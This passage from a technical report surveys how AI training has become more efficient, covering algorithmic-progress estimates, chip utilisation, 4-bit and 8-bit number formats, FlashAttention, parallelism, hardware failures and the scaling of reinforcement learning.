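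### What one recent model changed

Developers usually make many changes at once. Alibaba's Qwen team described one such set of changes in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. It scores higher on eight of fourteen pretraining benchmarks than its predecessor, which has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active. The table combines data from the report and the model card, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*.

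| Change | What it saves |
|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters (6 billion, down from 17 billion) | About 65% of the arithmetic per token |
| Lookup tables for short runs of tokens, with another 51 billion parameters | Arithmetic, and memory on the main chips, because the tables sit elsewhere |
| Gated delta-net and sparse attention layers | Arithmetic and memory on long inputs |
| Gates on the connections between layers | Trouble with unstable training |
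| Muon for some parameters and AdamW for others | Compute needed to reach a given loss |
| Full batch size from the start | Optimiser steps, and therefore time |

Only the saving from fewer active parameters is easy to quantify, and even that is not a compute-equivalent gain, which would also depend on how many tokens each model was trained on. Moonshot reports that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training K2, which came out a year earlier. That figure includes better data as well as the changes to attention, the experts and the connections between layers, so the gain from algorithms alone is probably smaller.

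### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the effect of individual changes by undoing them. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component for an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

| Modern component and the older alternative | Gain |
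|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each block, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, not plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order, not sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU in the feed-forward network, not GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling, not LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Each gain is less than a factor of 2, and the gains don't multiply. If they did, undoing four changes together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by only 1.33. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. An old component does extra harm in a new design because the other parts don't suit it. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

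The combined figures also depend on how they are estimated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, respectively.

The researchers took estimates for three other improvements from earlier work: about 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for data and 1.6-fold for tokenisers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold. The tokeniser figure varies a lot by language. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokeniser that handles Korean well and needs 527 tokens for an average Korean sample, compared with 906 for Qwen3's. Even with generous allowances, the 76-fold total is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

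### Two lines with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at each earlier token. The researchers trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, as already mentioned, and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

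The fitted curves show why it grows. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, the losses are

Transformer with older components: 74.9·C^(-0.089)

LSTM: 39.7·C^(-0.067)

Let C be the Transformer's training compute and C′ the compute an LSTM needs to match it. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio gives

C′/C ≈ 0.000077·C^0.328

The exponent 0.328 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, which would be zero if the slopes were equal. With this exponent, ten times the compute roughly doubles the gain.

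| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 1e16 | 14 |
| 1e18 | 62 |
| 1e20 | 280 |
| 1e22 | 1,300 |

For 2023, the researchers used a training budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, in line with the trend for notable models. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction, and a roughly 2.6-fold gain from everything else, including mixture of experts. These multiply to a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the gains add, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, or 88% together.

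This total replaces the 6,930 in the paper's first version, which people cited in the argument about data, and is a factor of 6.5 below Ho's estimate. If mixture of experts gave a sevenfold gain instead of the assumed twofold one, the total would rise to about 11,800 and close most of the gap. But many of the better mixture-of-experts recipes came after 2023, so they can't explain much of the progress before then.

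### Progress compared with what?

If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only increased its training compute 4.1-fold each year (the historical trend for notable models), their efficiency would have appeared to grow by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6, each year relative to an LSTM. It would not have grown relative to the first Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense Transformers stays twofold. The second result depends on assuming that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale. If that gain grows with scale, as the newer papers suggest, the comparison with dense Transformers would also show progress.

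Developers with small compute budgets have benefited much less. At 1e16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. Forethought used the paper's first version, which gave larger figures, to compare growing compute with a budget fixed at 1e18 FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with the fixed budget. Most of the gain with the fixed budget came from the Transformer.

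Some gains shrink with scale. Strict data filtering helps small runs most, and the careful comparison of optimisers found the same for Muon. A developer who tests an idea only on small models can therefore adopt something that stops helping at larger scale, or reject something that would have helped there.

### How far small runs can stretch

The largest Transformer run in these experiments took roughly 2e17 FLOP. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times that compute, so small errors in slope can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the LSTM's loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they varied the slope without fixing the loss at a scale they had tested, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of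 the progress, but the 3,360 figure is much less certain than it looks.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Plain gradient descent once seemed unworkable for Transformers, but careful tuning later removed much of its deficit. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they probably understate the value of components that help with long texts.

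Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the case for scale dependence persuasive but incomplete. The experiments left out post-training and did not test the effect of data. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

Larger tests would help, and the first ones need not cost much. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, one run of 1e22 FLOP on H100s costs about $16,000. The full experiment would cost many times more, because it needs tuning runs at several sizes and LSTMs, which process tokens one at a time, use modern chips inefficiently. A large developer could still afford it.

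### The dispute over progress since 2018

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes from these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer and the correction of its settings. His estimate combines a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for newer methods such as Muon.

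Byrnes counts other kinds of progress separately. Methods for handling long inputs matter, but he does not know how to measure their effect. Better software for particular chips saves money, but the savings are limited because chip utilisation can't exceed 100%. Data has improved a lot. Reinforcement learning and the ability to use tools have made models more capable in ways he does not think a single efficiency figure can measure.

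He suspects that some estimates of faster progress count the same gain twice. Suppose a company adds chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone might call the recovery a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms and also count all the new chips as growth in compute.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2. Its developer, Andrej Karpathy, put the training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but are weak evidence that it is right.

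One LessWrong commenter replied that open models contradict this view. Gundlach and colleagues tested about six innovations, while the commenter counted more than 40 and listed many from DeepSeek and Kimi models. These included finer-grained experts, load balancing without a penalty, and training models to predict several tokens at once. The commenter credited Muon alone with a roughly twofold gain.

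The commenter also compared three families of models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched the HellaSwag scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with about a tenth of the compute. According to the commenter, none of the three used distillation or text chosen to resemble the benchmarks, and Gopher even followed Kaplan's inefficient rule. No published method obviously explained Gopher's lead.

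Byrnes answered that data might explain the difference. Gopher's training set included 2.1 terabytes of books, while the other two families' training set had about 0.1 terabytes, and Gopher's also had far more news. The most efficient family was also the oldest, which makes the result odd evidence of progress over time. The comparison shows that developers can differ tenfold in efficiency at the same compute, but not how much of the difference comes from better text and how much from unpublished methods.

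The list of untested innovations is a better objection. Byrnes raised his own estimate from a factor of 3–5 to 10 after readers commented on an earlier draft. But a long list doesn't imply a large total, because gains that multiplied to a factor of 21.7 came to only 7.9 in practice. A co-author of the Gundlach paper added that Muon and several other items on the list fall outside the paper's period, which ends in mid-2023.

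Another reader questioned whether scale dependence had misled Ho and colleagues as much as Byrnes believes. Their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different amounts of compute. If newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the statistical method should in principle show no progress. In practice, newer models also tended to use more compute, so the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate in the data.

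## Getting more work out of each chip

Better data and algorithms reduce the number of FLOP a model needs. Developers can also make each FLOP cheaper, by buying better chips or by wasting less of the chips' time. The compute that goes into a model is

useful compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time running

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all four numbers for one training run. Beam is an open mixture-of-experts model developed by Reflection, with 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation averaged 18%. The run lasted 21.9 days, and 77% of that time, or about 1.46 million seconds, went into training steps that Reflection kept.

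6,144 × 2.25e15 × 0.18 × 1.46e6 ≈ 3.6e24 FLOP

As a check, C = 6ND gives 3.3e24 FLOP for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens.

The run used 3.23 million chip-hours. Reflection does not give a price, but at an assumed $4 per chip-hour the run would have cost $12.9 million. Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily and lower after each restart. If it had averaged 21% throughout, the run would have cost $1.8 million less. At 40%, it would have cost $5.8 million in total.

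DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, took almost the same amount of arithmetic, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the report's price of $2 an hour, that cost $5.3 million. An H800 has less than half the peak speed of a GB300, yet DeepSeek needed fewer chip-hours. Its utilisation works out at about 35% of the 16-bit peak. Doing most of the arithmetic in 8-bit, which has a higher peak, helped raise that figure. The reported hours also probably leave out downtime, since they are exactly 14.8 times the figure quoted per trillion tokens.

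Utilisation has tended to fall as chips have become faster. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for Meta's LLaMA 65B on 2,048 A100s, the generation before the H100. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 38–43% for a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. But the chips alone do not explain Beam's 18%. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on chips of the same Blackwell generation as the GB300, and the reported speeds imply about 44% in 16-bit. A mixture of experts spread over thousands of chips must move much more data.

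Some published figures are also wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared reported utilisation with the chips' own counters and found that some training software overstated one model's FLOP about threefold.

### Fewer bits per number

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight set the rough size of the number and seven hold its digits. Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move and need smaller circuits to multiply. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 8-bit multiplication runs twice as fast as 16-bit on the company's recent chips, and that 4-bit runs four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

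Rounding in low-precision formats can erase small parameter updates. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. If a parameter is 1 and the optimiser adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. After a thousand such updates the parameter should be 2, but it is still 1. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and make low-precision copies for the multiplications.

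Gradients need similar care. While training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 55 billion active parameters, Nvidia's engineers tried to reduce traffic between chips by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32-bit. Two small parts of the model contributed gradients at a twentieth of the normal weight, and these nearly disappeared from the sums. At about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise. The team fixed the problem by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and summing in 32-bit again (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

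4-bit formats also have a very small range. They can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software therefore divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor that brings the largest to about 6, and stores the factor with them. For example, with a factor of 0.005, the numbers 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become exactly 2, 4 and 6, so they lose no precision. But if the group also contains 3, the factor has to be 0.5, and the three small numbers become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, which all round to zero.

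Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers. DeepSeek-V3 used one scaling factor for every 128 values passed between layers and one for each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The 4-bit format MXFP4 uses groups of 32 and restricts their scaling factors to powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, with factors that can take values between powers of two, plus one factor for the whole matrix. The extra factors raise its storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

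Nvidia's 4-bit recipe includes several other fixes. Before multiplying two matrices to get the parameters' gradients, it mixes the numbers within each group, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. It mixes both matrices in the same way, so the mixing cancels out in the product. The recipe also rounds gradients up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average is right. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0. The recipe keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in higher precision.

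| What the chips store or compute | DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia's 4-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Most matrix multiplications | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Last few layers | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Attention, embeddings and output layer | 16- or 32-bit | 16- or 32-bit |
| Optimiser's running averages | 16-bit | 32-bit |
| Master parameters and summed gradients | 32-bit | 32-bit |

Even with these repairs, a parameter close to a rounding boundary can flip between two 4-bit values at every step, though its master copy barely moves. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) detected such parameters and moved each master copy to the nearest 4-bit value. This reduced the extra steps their 20-billion-parameter model needed to reach the target loss, compared with a 16-bit run, from 20% to 5%. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so the experiment did not measure the effect on training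 speed.

### What low precision costs and saves

DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. The H800 chip adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the team moved the partial sums to 32-bit after every 128 terms. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that no large open model had used 8-bit training before.

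The gaps are usually wider with 4-bit training. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens, and its final loss was about 1.5% higher than that of an 8-bit run. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro were almost identical (62.58 in 4-bit against 62.62 in 8-bit), but the coding average was lower (56.67 against 59.52). For Nemotron 3 Ultra, trained on 20 trillion tokens, Nvidia estimated that the gap to 16-bit was less than 0.4%. To make that estimate, the team copied the model at three points in the run, switched each copy to 16-bit and trained it for another 74 billion tokens.

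Short tests of 4-bit training recipes can be misleading. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. Their best recipe still failed on an 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4-bit. With the last 15% of the network in 16-bit, it reached a trillion tokens with a loss gap of just under 1.2%. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) warns that a recipe that works for one model may not work for another.

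The speedups are much smaller than the chips' specifications suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model was about 20% faster in 4-bit than in 16-bit. Hu's 8-billion-parameter model ran at 18,800 tokens per second per chip in 16-bit. It reached 27,600 with Nvidia's standard 4-bit software and 37,900 with the fastest of Hu's own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip.

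Using 4-bit numbers speeds up only part of each training step. If the multiplications that can use them take 60% of the step, making those multiplications four times as fast shortens the step by 45%, a 1.8-fold speedup. Even if they took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2.5-fold. Calculating the scaling factors and packing the numbers also takes time, but Hu's kernels save much of it by combining this work with neighbouring operations.

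The higher loss offsets part of the gain. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a developer needs about 22% more compute to make up for a loss that is 1% higher. One of Hu's 4-bit recipes was 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit, with a loss 0.87% higher, and another was 1.98 times as fast, with a loss 2.11% higher. Correcting for the higher loss reduces these gains to about 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold. Under DeepMind's formula, which includes a floor on the loss, closing the same gap requires more compute, and both gains fall to roughly 1.1-fold. These estimates are rough and probably pessimistic, because developers can close part of the gap by finishing the run in 16-bit.

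Reflection trained Beam mostly in BF16, on chips that can run six times as fast in 4-bit. *DeepSeek-V4* introduced 4-bit expert parameters only in post-training, to make the model cheaper to serve.

### Memory traffic and FlashAttention

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. A simple kernel reads its inputs from there, does its calculation and writes the result back. A series of simple kernels can therefore leave the arithmetic units waiting for data most of the time.

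Attention used to make inefficient use of chips. In a passage of 8,192 tokens, comparing every token with every other produces a table of 67 million scores. In 16-bit format, the table takes up 134 megabytes, more than the chip's fast on-chip memory can hold, and a layer needs many such tables. The standard method writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights that add up to 1, writes the weights to main memory, and reads them back to compute a weighted average of the tokens' values.

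*FlashAttention* (2022) removed most of this traffic. Its kernel loads a small block of tokens into fast memory, calculates their scores, and adds their weighted values to a running total. The correct weights depend on a sum over all the tokens, which isn't complete until the last block, so the kernel keeps a running sum and divides by it at the end. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the totals when a larger one appears, which keeps the numbers within range. The result is the same as before apart from rounding, but the full table never exists in memory.

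*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speedup at two to three times over a standard implementation. Later gains are smaller and depend on the chip. Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, which attention uses to compute its weights. FlashAttention-4 therefore replaces some exponentials with polynomial approximations, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Stashuk, Yu and Shah then gained another 7.3% on average in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026). Coding agents now write attention kernels too.

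How much this shortens a training run depends on the length of the text. In Beam's pretraining, the attention calculation itself made up only about 2% of the arithmetic. A less prominent kernel, which rescaled numbers between layers, mattered more because it occupied so much of the chip that communication had to wait. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

### Splitting the work across chips

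Llama 3's largest model has 405 billion parameters. Storing the parameters, gradients and optimiser's averages typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, so training the model needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory, or more than 80 H100s, before counting any working data. Meta combined four ways of dividing the work across chips.

- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, so chips have to exchange results within every layer.
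- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers, and data passes along the line.
- Context parallelism splits a long passage into segments.
- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model different text and then combines the gradients.

A pipeline leaves chips idle while it fills and empties. The idle time, as a share of the working time, is

(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of chip groups in the line, M is the number of small batches that pass through, and V is the number of separate sets of layers on each group. With 16 groups, 16 batches and one set of layers each, idle time is 94% of working time. If each group instead holds eight smaller sets from different parts of the model, it falls to 12%, at the price of more communication.

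Adding chips usually lowers utilisation, because each copy of the model gets a smaller share of the batch. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41% for Llama 3 when Meta doubled the number of chips to 16,384. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, reports a drop from 59.1% to 55.2% between 3,072 and 12,288 chips, so four times the chips still did about 3.7 times the work.

Engineers avoid much of the delay from communication by transferring data while the chips do other calculations. DeepSeek-V3's experts were on different machines, and exchanging data between them took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek rearranged the pipeline so that the chips worked on one batch while another batch's data was being transferred. Reflection kept the heaviest traffic within a rack, where links are about 18 times as fast as those between racks.

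### Time lost to failures

When one chip fails, the whole run usually has to stop and restart from a saved copy. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The unexpected interruptions amount to about one per six years of a single chip's work. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

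Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Reflection's share for Beam was 77%, partly because it used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days, but also because the run needed 103 recoveries. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, then took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. After Reflection made several fixes, including changes to how it detected faults and how often it saved the model, the useful share rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

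*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training. ByteDance's system keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines without waiting to find the faulty one. Finding it can be slow because some chips produce wrong results without any error message. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to identify such chips.

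### Telling hardware gains from software gains

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Most of the rise came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The estimate uses purchase prices and peak speeds, so it leaves out changes in utilisation. It also multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number processed, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain.

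Chips have also become more energy efficient. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. A B200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 1,000 watts and peaks at 2,250 trillion. At those peaks, the B200 does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per watt, not counting power for cooling and networking.

These trends help to separate the causes of a fall in cost. Suppose the price of training an equally good model drops tenfold in two years. Chips that improve by 49% a year account for a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from higher utilisation, shorter number formats, and better data and algorithms. Only better data and algorithms count as software progress.

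### Where the gains stop

Raising utilisation from Beam's 21% to 100% would reduce chip-hours by less than a factor of five, and no large run gets close to 100%. *LLMQ* (2025) found that one Nvidia chip, the L40S, reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a single large multiplication, even with no other chips to wait for. A developer who raises utilisation from 40% to 60% saves a third of the chip-hours, but can't repeat that saving, because it would require 90% utilisation.

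Number formats also have little room left to shrink. Halving 4 bits again would leave 2, enough for only four values, and 4-bit training already needs several corrective techniques to work.

Each increase in a chip's arithmetic speed brings a smaller benefit than the last unless memory and networks keep up. Suppose a chip spends half of each training step on multiplication and half waiting for data. Doubling its arithmetic speed shortens the step by a quarter, and doubling it again shortens the new step by only a sixth. Utilisation falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20%. Even with much faster arithmetic, the step would still take at least half its original time because the wait for data would not change.

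## Post-training and reinforcement learning

Pretraining can keep chips busy because the text already exists and a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its own training text, one token at a time. Developers have found several ways to make this step more efficient. Reinforcement learning also accounts for much of the recent progress in AI, because the first models trained heavily with it improved greatly with little extra training compute.

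### One step of reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which a model with 8 billion parameters trains on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the software draws 48 problems from a set of about 53,000. The model makes 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, for a total of 768. Each rollout can contain up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 tokens of solution. A program then checks the answers and gives each rollout a score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software updates the model's parameters to make the successful rollouts more likely and the failures less likely.

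A rollout's effect on the update depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the average score for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A success on a hard problem therefore affects the update more than a success on an easy one.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A correct solution may include thousands of tokens of wrong turns, and the update makes them more likely along with the useful steps. Training favors the useful steps only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successful ones. In pretraining, every token has its own correct answer, so the model learns much more from each one.

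### Why generation takes most of the time

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation still takes most of the time because the model produces tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each one. At 16-bit precision, an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read. Generating a rollout of 14,336 tokens therefore takes at least 70 seconds on one chip, however fast the chip's arithmetic is.

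Suppose 64 H100s share the 768 rollouts, and every rollout runs to full length. Each chip can generate its 12 rollouts in parallel, but this takes at least 70 seconds. The update can process all the tokens of a rollout together, so at 40% utilisation it takes about 21 seconds.

Rollouts of uneven length make the imbalance worse. If the average rollout has 5,000 tokens but the longest has 14,336, the update takes about 7 seconds and generation still takes 70. Most of the generating chips have too little work while the last few rollouts finish. Slow generation also left Olmo 3's training chips idle for most of this stage.

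### Making each step cheaper

One remedy is to overlap generation and training. Some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. In the older version, the training chips make several updates from each large batch of rollouts, but they still have to wait for the batch to finish. A newer method, PipelineRL, sends the new parameters to the generating chips after every update, and those chips use them to continue their unfinished rollouts. The training chips pause only if they get too far ahead, and a limit of eight steps worked best. Khatri and colleagues found that both methods eventually reached about the same performance, but PipelineRL needed much less compute to get there because fewer chips were idle.

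The drawback is that the model learns partly from text that an older version of it wrote. To correct for this, the software weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older version. If the older version gave a token a 20% chance and the current one gives it 30%, its weight is 1.5. A cap on the weights prevents a few tokens from dominating the update.

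Developers can also choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is

p^16 + (1 − p)^16

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group get the same score is close to zero at p = 0.5, about 19% at p = 0.9, and 85% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, since a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. This avoids generating useless rollouts. They also left groups with identical scores out of the update, which improved the final result but didn't reduce the number of rollouts generated.

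The remaining way to get more from each rollout is to improve the environment, which consists of the task, any tools the model may use, and the program that scores the result. If a faulty scoring program rewards wrong answers, the model learns to produce them. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is sceptical of the idea that companies have so far used large amounts of compute on very poor environments, so that good ones would bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Developers already spend heavily on environments and have presumably been improving them for some time, so the existing trend in capabilities probably already includes part of the benefit.

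### A method's ceiling and its efficiency

To compare methods, Khatri and colleagues tracked the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the model solved as training went on. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this share follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens out. They fitted it with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the method would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method gets close to its ceiling with less compute if M is smaller or, beyond the halfway point, if B is larger.

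A method can be efficient and still have a low ceiling. Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 20% with B = 2. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, while Method Y has a ceiling of 60% and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 48.2% | 52.0% |
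| 16,000 | 49.5% | 57.6% |

A developer who compared methods X and Y at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X, which needs only about 2,800 to match Y's result. Switching to Y would give a compute-equivalent gain of 0.7, which is a loss. At 8,000 GPU-hours, Y solves more problems than X could with any amount of compute, so the gain is infinite. Compute-equivalent gains work well for measuring improvements in efficiency, but not when a new method raises the maximum achievable performance.

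The learning curves of real methods cross in the same way. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on the model's output from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens per rollout, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better. Larger batches had the same effect.

Individual changes are harder to classify. Two changes to a basic recipe each raised the ceiling: using a different loss function and computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. The second raised it from 52% to 61%. The chips used for generation and training run different software, so the probabilities they calculate differ slightly, and the extra precision reduces those differences. But reversing one change at a time in the finished recipe, ScaleRL, barely moved the ceiling and mainly affected efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the value of a component in pretraining depended on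 the other components.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, or about $1.6 million at $4 an hour. Most comparisons used up to 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run used 100,000, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. Predictions like this let a developer drop a weak method before paying for a full run. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, the leading groups rely on such predictions, but academics have struggled to reproduce them, partly for lack of stable training set-ups. Later work, such as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), covers how best to allocate the compute for generating rollouts.

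Nearly all the runs behind the curves were on mathematics, with some on code, and the fits predict success only on problems like those used in training. The ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of problems. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute, so a developer who reaches the ceiling can start again from a better pretrained model.

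### Starting from a low base

Reinforcement learning compute could grow quickly at first because it started from such a low level. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

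A second or third tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds far more to total training compute than the first. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total. If it uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks further increases in reinforcement learning compute will soon become impractical. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare extra training with letting models think longer when they are used. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that most future gains from this training will require models to write much longer answers, which makes them more expensive to run.

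This may be too pessimistic, because the comparison reflects the training methods and environments OpenAI had at the time, and better ones would get more from the same compute. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains over the preceding months to more reinforcement learning compute, but they did not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

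### The gain from the first reasoning models

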